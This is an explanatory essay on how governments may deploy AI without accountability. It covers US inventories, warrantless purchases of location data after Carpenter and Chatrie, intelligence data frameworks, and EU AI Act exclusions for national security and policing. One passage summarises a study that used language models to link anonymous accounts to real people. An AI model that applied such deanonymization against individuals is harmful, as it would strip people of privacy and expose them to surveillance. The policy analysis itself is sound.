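# Whether governments can use legal loopholes and weak fail-safe rules to deploy AI without accountability

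## The charge and the terms it turns on

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to select people for investigation, check benefit claims, vet migrants and plan military operations. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for most federal uses. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Both sets of rules exclude whole fields, most importantly national security. US officials can also waive some requirements for individual systems, and some EU requirements take effect only years after the Act became law. Critics charge that governments can therefore deploy AI without answering for what happens. *Government Use of AI*, a web page by the US privacy group EPIC, calls such use "almost entirely unregulated and largely opaque". Sill (2026) makes a similar complaint from the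 free-market side in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a Reason Foundation commentary that calls for enforceable accountability covering vendors' systems as well as agencies' own.

US immigration agents use a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the face of someone they meet and search for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota, where the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent thousands of agents in 2026 for Operation Metro Surge. Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. If the app put the wrong name to a face and agents locked up a citizen because of it, the people involved would include whoever chose the databases, whoever set the score at which the app reports a match, the manager who decided how far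 agents could rely on it, and the agent who made the arrest. Which of them would have to explain the mistake, and to whom? More people may soon be involved, because Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency behind much of the campaign, plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies a face-scanning app that checks immigration status, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026).

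Nobody has a full count of such systems. The best partial count is the US federal inventory, which OMB compiles each year from agencies' own reports. The latest edition, published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The federal government labels AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the number of high-impact uses at 445, or 12.3% of the total.

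Global Government Forum reports a 105% rise in AI uses because it starts from an early 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings reports 69%, which fits the later count of 2,133. Part of the increase also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* a spokeswoman attributes this to fuller reporting, including research projects that NASA used to leave out. The other agencies still added about 1,000 uses.

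The inventory's omissions matter more for the charge. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from reporting, so the total leaves out their systems entirely. The guidance also lets other agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk instead of use by use. At the same time, the total overstates the number of systems in use, because about half the entries are plans, retired tools or systems still in development.

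### Accountability, transparency and liability

The word "accountability" has come to mean almost anything good about government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

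An agency that publishes a brochure about its AI does not meet the definition, because it chose what to tell the public and nobody could question it. An agency that answers a parliamentary committee's questions comes closer, but still falls short if the committee can do nothing with the answers. Scholars dispute this point, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise giving an account is effectively voluntary. He uses the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can get a wrong put right. The consequence may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

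Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political (parliaments, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups and the public). He has doubts about the social kind, which often lacks the power to judge or sanction. Because each forum has its own standards, a public body faces what he calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor might approve of a benefits algorithm because it reduces fraud for less money, while a court might rule against it because claimants never got a hearing.

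Transparency is necessary for accountability in this sense, but not sufficient. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, report that DHS and ICE fell short of even the Trump administration's minimal disclosure standards. But a complete inventory would still not oblige any official to answer questions about Mobile Fortify.

Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, one of the consequences that one kind of forum, a court, can impose. Either can exist without the other. A city that settles a lawsuit pays without explaining anything, while a minister who resigns after a hostile inquiry has answered for the failure but may owe no money.

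Accountability also concerns past conduct. Bovens separates it from control, which includes orders, budgets and any rule that steers conduct in advance. Most AI rules, including requirements for tests and impact assessments, are forms of control. They still affect accountability, because an agency that never tested a system has no results to explain, and a court has little to judge the agency by.

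### The problem of many hands

In July 2025, US marshals arrested a Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint after a facial recognition search wrongly linked her to a case in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that the North Dakota police treated the match alone as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

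A software maker, a police department, a detective and a team of marshals all had some part in putting Lipps in jail, and each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens describes four ways forums cope with this. They can hold the organisation itself to account and ignore who did what. They can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone, as parliaments do with ministers. They can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which is quick and usually unfair. Or they can judge each individual by their own contribution.

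Lipps's lawyers have combined two of these methods by suing both the organisation and one individual. Bovens considers it fairest to judge individuals by their contribution, but this depends on someone being able to reconstruct the contributions, which AI may make harder. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that hands traffic, energy, policing and budgets to one system with several goals to balance. Police patrols grow in some districts and investment shrinks in others, and no single official can fully explain how the system settled the trade-offs, because the decisive choices were made in its design. This thought experiment shows only that the problem could arise. When a detective acts on a face match, the old methods still work reasonably well if the police kept records.

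### Loopholes and breaches

A loophole is a way to lawfully do what a rule was meant to prevent, because the rule's wording or scope doesn't cover it. People use the word for several different things, and an invented country helps to distinguish them. Its parliament has passed two laws. One requires the police to get a warrant before obtaining a phone's location from a telephone company. The other requires every public body to test face-matching software for errors before using it.

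The police want to know who attended a meeting, so they buy the location records from a data broker. The warrant law covers telephone companies, and no rule addresses purchases. Conduct that no rule addresses is called a gap.

An exemption is a clause that puts an organization outside a law from the start, without anyone having to apply for it. For example, an intelligence service may legally use untested face-matching software at a railway station if the law that requires testing exempts the service.

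The border agency has no such clause, but the law allows a senior official to sign a waiver, which excuses a particular system from the test.

The tax office buys its software in the spring after parliament passes the testing law. The law's late start date creates a loophole. The duty to test begins three years after the purchase, so the office can run the system untested until then, and longer if parliament has exempted systems already in use.

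Finally, the prison service skips the test because testing is a nuisance. It has no exemption, waiver or grace period, so it is breaching the rule rather than using a loophole.

These differences determine whom a forum can question. A waiver leaves a named official and a signed decision, so an auditor can ask for the reasons. For an exemption, the legislators who wrote it would have to answer, and for a gap there may be no decision to ask about. A breach is in one way the easiest case because a court has a rule to apply, provided that somebody finds out and has the right to sue. Critics of government AI often call breaches loopholes. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB explicitly required. Leaving a required field blank breaks the rule, though it doesn't prove that the agency skipped the safeguard itself.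 Enforcement might reduce these omissions, but tighter wording would do little.

An exemption becomes a loophole when a government uses it for something outside the reason it was granted. A welfare ministry does this if it routes an ordinary fraud detector through the intelligence service to escape the test it would otherwise face. But when a parliament exempts its spies on purpose, a spy who uses the exemption for that purpose is doing what parliament intended, and "loophole" seems an unfair word for it. Some of the hardest disputes are about which uses the reason for an exemption covers, and the exemption's text rarely settles them.

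### Black holes and grey holes

The legal terms for gaps in the rule of law come from the debate over emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus (2006) says a legal black hole arises when a statute explicitly frees the executive from the requirements of the rule of law or explicitly shuts out the courts. His best-known example is the detention of foreigners at Guantánamo Bay, which the US government claimed was beyond the reach of federal judges. A grey hole has rules, and perhaps even a tribunal, but they bind so loosely that they "pretty well permit government to do as it pleases", in Dyzenhaus's words, quoted in *Legal Holes* (Ben-Asher, 2009). He calls grey holes disguised black holes and wants judges to be especially wary of them, because a government in a grey hole can claim to act under law and gain legitimacy from that claim.

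The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule accepts the categories but draws the opposite lesson. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2009) argues that both kinds of hole are part of the structure of American administrative law, and that the hope of removing them is "utopian". (The title refers to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that legal rules cannot govern emergencies.) The argument starts from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and gives people a general right to challenge them in court. In Ben-Asher's account, black holes come from the Act's definition of "agency", its exception for military and foreign affairs functions, and its exception for matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Anyone shut out by these exclusions must find a special route to court, and there may be none. Grey holes come from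 flexible standards such as "arbitrary and capricious", which judges can apply so leniently in wartime that the government nearly always wins.

Dyzenhaus thinks judges can shrink such holes by reading real protections into rules that offer little. If Vermeule is right, reformers can move the holes but not abolish them. The worry that the exclusions have outgrown their origins has some historical support. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) points out that neither the Defense Department nor the Central Intelligence Agency existed when Congress passed the Act.

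A body exempt from the rules on AI may still have to respect the constitution, data-protection law and the law of wrongful arrest. It is in a legal black hole only if those laws cannot hold it accountable either. Grey holes are the more likely danger where the AI rules do apply. For example, an agency might satisfy a duty of human oversight on paper by having an official click "approve" four hundred times a day.

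### Fail-safes and the people who can intervene

A fail-safe is a design that automatically puts a system into its safe state when something goes wrong. The safe state is the condition that does the least harm while people deal with the fault. An override is a person's power to reject or reverse a single output, while stop authority is a named person's power to suspend the whole system. Human review is a person's check of an output before or after it takes effect. An appeal is the affected person's way to have someone reconsider the decision.

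A fail-safe in a face-scanning app might automatically refuse to return a name when the photograph is too blurred. An agent who disbelieves the name on the screen and lets the person go has used an override. A rule that requires only an override therefore depends on an agent, who may be tired or hurried, spotting the error in time.

### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as its supporters could wish, the charge is an argument with four premises.

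1. Public bodies can lawfully use consequential AI, meaning AI that affects people's rights, safety or livelihood, outside the rules written for AI. To refute this, a defender of the rules would have to show that the gaps, exemptions, waivers and late start dates cover only trivial uses, or that other AI rules of similar strength bind the bodies that the main rules leave out.

2. Public bodies do use these openings. Legal texts cannot settle this. Waiver records, contracts and inventories could refute it if they showed that agencies hardly ever take a system outside the rules. An absence of records would refute nothing, given that the most secretive bodies need not report.

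3. Where the AI rules do apply, their duties on fail-safes and overrides are weak. The counter-evidence would be a binding duty to build in a safe state, along with results from real agencies in which reviewers caught a good share of wrong outputs.

4. General law does not make up the difference. General law means the law that binds governments whatever tools they use: constitutional rights, administrative procedure, data protection, discrimination law and claims for damages. The premise fails if courts, auditors or inquiries have regularly used it to make governments explain an AI system, stop it and compensate people, and have done so soon enough to help them.

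*Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* (Bateman and Powles, 2021) is an early attempt to measure how general law performs on government AI. It scored the law around four government systems from zero to four on each of six tests: whether citizens could know how the system worked, whether specific legislation authorised it, whether the law treated people as individuals, whether it protected basic rights, whether people could contest the outcome before an independent court, and whether they could get a remedy. Live facial recognition by British police scored highest, with 11 out of 24, followed by Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme with 8, a transfer of British patients' health data to Google DeepMind with 5, and COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts consult in sentencing, with 4. All four scored zero on specific legislation. The scores are the two lawyers' own judgements on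 cases that were already notorious, and they predate the AI Act, so they do not show how the law performs on an ordinary system today. They do suggest that the premise is a matter of degree, because the police system scored three out of four on contestability under law that was not written for AI.

New cases keep testing the charge that governments can deploy AI without accountability. In a 2026 lawsuit, plaintiffs allege that DHS used technology to identify people who had observed and protested against immigration agents, then revoked their fast-track airport and border privileges (Fischler, 2026, *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*). If the court makes DHS explain how it identified them and can order a remedy, that counts against the charge, regardless of any exemptions in the AI rules.

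The charge depends on some of its premises more than others. If general law holds governments accountable, the charge fails however many openings the AI rules contain. If fail-safe duties are strong, the charge still holds for every body they don't reach. If agencies seldom use the openings, it is still true that they can, but there is much less reason to hurry.

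## Data that agencies buy or borrow instead of obtaining by warrant

The clearest gap in the American rules concerns data, and it opened before AI played much part in it. Police usually need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where someone has been, but agencies buy similar records without one from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data. The gap matters more now because AI can turn such records into profiles of a great many people at little cost.

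### Warrants for phone location

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police searching for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a magistrate, who must first find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must also specify what the police may search. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that the government also conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, even if no one enters a building.

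Records held by companies were long an exception to the warrant requirement. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their deposit slips, and telephone subscribers had none in the numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily given the information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they share with a company. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. It treated the location records differently from bank records such as deposit slips because they reveal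 far more about a person's life, and because people don't really choose to share them when living without a mobile phone is hardly practical. The Court left open whether police would also need a warrant for a shorter period.

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court removed the time limit in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were inside a drawn boundary at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union, then longer tracks for nine of them, then three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that it had never needed the warrant because two hours of data reveal little. Five justices disagreed and held that police conduct a search when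 they access a person's phone location history, however short the period. A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The warrant made the police more accountable in this case because a magistrate saw the request beforehand and Chatrie, who knew what they had asked for, could challenge it afterwards. The challenge may still fail, since courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. But an agency that buys data needs no magistrate's approval, and the people in the dataset may never learn of the purchase.

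### The argument that a purchase is not a search

According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies hold that the *Carpenter* warrant requirement covers only records that the government compels a company to produce.

1. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant only for a search or a seizure.
2. People generally lose its protection for information they pass to a company.
3. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* make an exception only for location records that the government compels a company to hand over.
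4. A broker that sells its data does so voluntarily.

If all four hold, agencies can buy location data without a warrant.

Hardly anyone disputes that the Fourth Amendment covers only searches and seizures. Critics object that this doesn't settle whether agencies should need a warrant for data they buy or borrow, because Congress can require one where the Constitution does not, as several bills would.

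The premise about information passed to companies looks weaker after *Chatrie*. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary phone use as sharing private information, "which then can be freely passed on to the government", but it did not overrule the 1970s cases. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the old doctrine still covered those records. If he is right, an agency that buys such records may not need to rely on the distinction between buying data and compelling a company to hand it over.

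For location data, the question depends almost entirely on the third premise, and the majority opinion has language that supports each side. It says early on that the police intrude when they "demand" the information, and both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved orders to companies. But the holding uses the word "access", and the reasoning rests on how much the records reveal, which is the same whether the government compels the company or pays it. Alito read the majority as requiring a warrant whenever the police get phone location data from another party, even for a short period, though dissenters have some incentive to make a ruling sound broad, and the Court was not considering a purchase. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, law professor Solove (2026) calls *Chatrie* the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century, but answers "Maybe" to whether the government can still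 buy personal data from brokers.

The fourth premise is true of the broker, but the broker isn't the person whose movements are for sale. Agencies reply that anyone can buy the data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US spy agencies. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) lists companies, non-profits and foreign adversaries among the customers and describes the agencies as buying "like these other purchasers". This is a fair point about privacy, because a warrant rule for American agencies would leave the same records with everyone else. But the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, which a hedge fund with their location history cannot do, and the Fourth Amendment exists to restrain the government.

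Gorsuch's property approach might help the agencies here. He relied on the agreement between Google and its users, which called the data "your" information, let users edit or delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Someone who accepted an app's terms allowing resale would have a weaker claim. But Gorsuch also pointed out that officials conduct a search when they enlist a private party to look on their behalf. An agency that hired a broker to track particular people would therefore have a weaker legal position than one that bought an existing dataset.

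Whether or not they compelled anyone to hand over the data, intelligence agencies can also argue that *Carpenter* doesn't cover their collection, because the Court said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security.

### Known purchases

In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, along with data from other apps that had millions of users in the United States. The next year the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data aggregated from smartphones, including phones in the United States. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day, some of which include people's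 browsing history and the contents of their communications. Just Security, which describes all three cases, notes that the Pentagon admits to being a customer but has not revealed how much it buys. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, which has become a point of dispute in its contracts with AI companies.

These figures don't measure how much surveillance took place. The 98 million downloads came from people all over the world, and the public does not know how many of their records the military looked at. The agencies may not have known either. EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) summarises an advisory panel's finding that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it. The panel also found that the agencies had no common position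 on what *Carpenter* required, so the argument about compulsion was never settled doctrine across the government.

Law enforcement agencies also buy data. In March 2026, three months before *Chatrie*, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). In September 2026, ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases, with statistics on how much sensitive data they buy and some of what they spend. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that this has widened the transparency gap between the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, and that law enforcement should have to disclose its purchases too.

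ODNI maintains that purchased data often has critical intelligence value, while the Pentagon has justified its purchases only in the most general terms. Police clearly find location data valuable. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 two years later, although the *Chatrie* majority noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works. But police sought that data with warrants, so the figures don't show that investigators need to get it without one. The agencies' case is stronger for intelligence work that has no suspect yet. An analyst looking for unknown foreign agents in a large dataset could not show probable cause about anyone in it, so a warrant rule would in practice forbid the search. The deepest disagreement here is probably over whether that is a reason to reject the rule or the purpose of having one.

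### The 2024 framework

The intelligence agencies have rules for buying data, but those rules don't require a warrant. ODNI published a framework in May 2024 and later replaced it with a memorandum of the same name. The memorandum sets general principles for all commercial data and stricter steps for data it classes as sensitive.

Data that an agency buys or gets as a free trial count as sensitive if the agency expects them to include a "substantial volume" of information that identifies Americans. They also count as sensitive if it expects more than a trivial amount of data that someone could trace to a specific American and that concern matters such as race, religion, political opinions, health or finances. The same applies if it expects more than a trivial amount of data on activities that, for example, establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period or reveal a person's affiliations.

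Before acquiring sensitive data, the agency must identify a mission that needs them, confirm its legal authority, assess the risks to privacy and security, check the data's origin and quality as far as feasible, and consider techniques such as filtering or anonymising. It must then decide whether the value of the data likely outweighs the risks it cannot reduce. The head of the agency, or a sufficiently senior delegate, approves the purchase and must document the analysis.

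The procedure creates records that an inspector or a congressional committee could request, but the agency does the weighing itself and needs no outside approval. The memorandum also leaves important terms undefined. A Just Security article objects that each agency decides what counts as a substantial volume or a pattern of life, and which safeguards to apply. It also criticises the framework for not naming location data as sensitive. The test would cover a dataset that follows Americans for months, but an agency has more room to argue that it doesn't cover brief or scattered records, which the Court protected in *Chatrie*. In 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info*, one lawmaker complained that the framework did not make clear which kinds of information agencies can obtain.

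An agency can skip the steps in an emergency if it completes them promptly afterwards. It can also skip them for research and development if it notifies ODNI beforehand and an ethics board or something similar oversees the work. This exception might well cover data for developing an AI model, though the agency would need to do the full assessment before using the data for anything else. The memorandum also forbids agencies to take adverse action against people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, which leaves room for action based partly on someone's taking part in a protest.

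The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) sets stricter and clearer rules than the ODNI framework. It grades datasets on a five-step sensitivity scale. General location data within the United States are moderately sensitive, precise location data are highly sensitive, and persistent location data are extremely sensitive. For the top grade, analysts need approval before each query, on top of the restrictions for the lower grades. The memorandum is dated 7 May 2026, two years after the ODNI framework, and it gives units nine months to adopt compliant policies. Units can also request waivers.

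None of this binds agencies outside the intelligence community, such as ICE. Spy agencies have rules for buying data but largely decide for themselves what those rules require, which is close to what Dyzenhaus would call a grey hole.

### What language models change

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* the Court gave weight to the resources that surveillance used to require. Following someone took so many officers that the police rarely did it for long, and people could reasonably count on that. The US Army's domestic spying programme during the Vietnam War, for example, used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent.

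Software had reduced the effort involved well before language models arrived. Palantir, a data analysis company, sold ICE a tool that linked records across government and commercial databases. Analysts generally have to sort information into categories before using such tools, which can only link records that share an identifier, such as a name or phone number. Removing names from a dataset therefore gave some protection.

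Language models weaken that protection because they can match people by what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether a system using these models could link anonymous accounts to real people or to the same person's other accounts. A model extracted clues such as jobs, places and interests from each account's posts. The system then searched a large pool of profiles for those with the most similar clues, and a model compared the best candidates and chose one or declined to answer. The researchers tested it on accounts whose owners they already knew, including Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, with the direct links removed. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none.

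People who openly link their accounts may be less careful about what they post, so the attack might succeed less often against someone trying hard to hide. But it needed only publicly available models, and an intelligence agency would have more data than the researchers did. The researchers also doubted that AI companies could block such uses, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking.

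This causes a problem for the 2024 framework, whose test for sensitive data includes information that someone could trace to an individual by correlating it with other sources. The agency normally applies the test before it buys, but anonymous posts that nobody could trace in 2024 may be easy to trace now. The agency has to redo the analysis if it learns something about the data that would materially change it, but the memorandum doesn't cover cases where the model improves but the data stay the same.

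A Just Security article also cites studies in which models accurately inferred political ideology and demographic traits from text that did not mention them. An analyst could therefore start with a trait instead of a suspect and ask who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE. The article describes this as possible but not as something an agency has done.

Searches like this would wrongly flag many people even if the model were good. Suppose a dataset covers a million people, of whom 1,000 plan to join a protest. If the model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it returns 900 correct names and 9,990 wrong ones. An analyst who fears blame for a missed threat more than for a false alarm has little reason to discard the list. People on it might be refused a visa or questioned further at the border without learning why, and they would have no warrant to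 challenge.

### Borrowed searches

An agency can also avoid a rule by having someone else run the search. San Francisco and Austin forbid their police to use facial recognition, but in 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked other forces to run the searches for them. San Francisco police had made at least five requests since 2019, none of which produced a match. Austin police had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department since 2020, and some appeared to identify a suspect.

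The San Francisco police requests breached the city's ordinance rather than exploiting a loophole in it. The ordinance covers information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself, and a police spokesman conceded that the requests had violated it. The wording was already adequate, but the department faced no consequences from the city. A ban that covered only the use of the software by a city's own officers would leave a gap.

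Federal agencies also borrow data. Flock, a private company, sells police forces cameras that read number plates and lets them search one another's cameras. In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained search logs from an Illinois police department. The logs showed more than 4,000 searches that state and local officers around the country had run at the federal government's request, as an informal favour to federal agents, or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so it benefited from the network without making a purchase that an auditor or legislator could have questioned. An officer who does such a favour breaks the law in states that forbid police to share plate data for immigration enforcement, but may break no rule in other states.

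Borrowing divides responsibility between the officer who runs a search and the officer who acts on the result, who answer to different town councils. Police forces have good reasons to share evidence, though, and an officer who receives a name from a neighbouring force may not know how they found it. San Francisco's ordinance therefore excuses a department that receives such information without asking for it, as long as the department records that it did.

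## Security exemptions and late start dates

The FBI buys location data without a warrant, taking advantage of a gap in the law that Congress never addressed. Lawmakers and presidents have deliberately exempted intelligence and much of defence from the main AI rules and written exceptions for the police. The European Union has also postponed its strictest AI requirements by more than a year.

### What the EU excludes

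The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whoever runs it. It can cover systems run by a software company or an ordinary police force, but not those an intelligence service uses for other work. A welfare ministry that routed its fraud detector through the intelligence service would therefore be breaking the Act rather than using a loophole, because detecting benefit fraud isn't a national security purpose.

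The word "exclusively" also narrows the exclusion. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a system with both a security purpose and an ordinary one, such as law enforcement, must comply with the Act. A security system also comes under the Act once someone puts it to civilian or police use. If an agency bought a face-matching tool to find terrorists and then let detectives use it on shoplifters, the exclusion would no longer cover the detectives' searches.

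The Act normally covers an organisation outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. A separate exemption applies to foreign public authorities that work with European police or courts under a cooperation agreement, as long as the foreign side provides adequate safeguards for people's rights. A US agency could run a face search for a European force on these terms without following the Act. San Francisco police similarly had other forces run searches for them, but European lawmakers foresaw the practice and required safeguards.

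### Who decides what counts as national security

The agency itself initially decides whether the exclusion applies. It does not have to apply for the exclusion, notify a regulator or register the system, so an auditor may have no document to request, whereas a waiver would produce one.

Courts can, in principle, review a government's decision to invoke national security. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and governments have argued that EU judges therefore cannot examine whether a measure really serves that purpose. The EU Court of Justice rejected the broad form of that argument in October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or pass it to the authorities. The Court held that a government cannot make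 EU law inapplicable merely by acting in the name of national security. It described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. In a 2022 case from Ireland, the Court added that even particularly serious crime does not count as a threat to national security.

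These rulings probably help less with AI than they seem to. EU law applied in the telecoms cases because the companies had to process the data. The Court accepted that when security services intercept communications themselves, without placing duties on a company, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply. The AI Act's exclusion is broader because it also covers private companies working for a security purpose.

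A court could still ask whether the purpose was really national security. A police force that claimed the exclusion to catch burglars should lose. But if a security service used software to score members of a protest movement for signs of extremism, it would say it was looking for terrorists, and much of its evidence would be secret. A judge could fairly easily decide whether that purpose counted as national security, but would struggle to check whether it was the real one. No court could consider the case until someone outside the service learned that the software existed.

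### Live facial recognition by the police

The police have no general exclusion from the Act. Article 5 forbids them to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mostly means live facial recognition on cameras. Police may use it for three purposes despite the ban:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
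- to find or identify suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list runs from terrorism and murder to drug trafficking and armed robbery.

These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them, and a state can choose to allow only some. Police need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approving body must have objective evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the period, area and people strictly necessary. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, register the system, and report each use to two regulators. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. The rules on buying data do not impose requirements this strict on American agencies.

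The procedure is weakest in emergencies. In a justified case of urgency, police can switch the system on first and request approval within 24 hours. Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer, so the cameras could keep running while a judge considers the request, unless national law provides otherwise. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results, but by then officers may have arrested someone because of a match. Article 5 forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but national criminal procedure largely determines what happens to the arrest and to any evidence that followed from it.

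The Act's definitions probably create a larger loophole than its exceptions. The ban covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines as work on criminal offences and threats to public security. Immigration officers who scanned a crowd for people without residence permits could argue that they were enforcing administrative law. They would then have to satisfy the EU's general data-protection rules on biometric data, but not the conditions in Article 5.

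The ban also covers only identification without significant delay. Police can't avoid it by waiting a few minutes, but searching yesterday's footage falls into a different category. The 2024 Act requires police to request approval for those searches within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a suspect. That requirement is one of the high-risk rules, which lawmakers have since postponed.

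It is unclear whether the Act's ban on remote identification would cover a European version of Mobile Fortify, the app that US immigration agents use to scan faces. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", which may not describe an officer holding a phone up to someone he has stopped. Even if the ban did not apply, the app would probably still count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that identify people in migration and border control.

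### The closed part of the register

The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, and the public can search most of it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration or border control, including biometric systems used for these purposes, go into a secure section. Only the European Commission and the national authorities that supervise these fields can open it. Under the 2024 text, entries in this section also omit the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of its assessed impact on fundamental rights.

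An asylum seeker who suspects that software scored her application cannot look it up in the closed section, and neither can her lawyer or a journalist. In Bovens's terms, the closed section removes the social forum and much of the political one but keeps an administrative forum. This might work well if the supervisors have enough staff and curiosity, since they can demand documents that campaigners could never get. It is also much better than the national security exclusion, under which there is no entry at all.

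### American agencies outside the civilian rules

The American rules exempt some agencies regardless of what they use AI for. M-25-21, the main federal memorandum on AI use, which OMB issued in April 2025, exempts intelligence agencies from some of its requirements. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on buying AI, exempts them from all of its requirements. An intelligence agency can therefore buy software to screen job applicants without following the purchasing rules that the Labor Department would have to follow for the same product. A government that tried to avoid the rules by running an ordinary fraud detector through an intelligence agency would be more likely to succeed in the US than in the EU, although the laws that limit each agency's mission might still prevent it.

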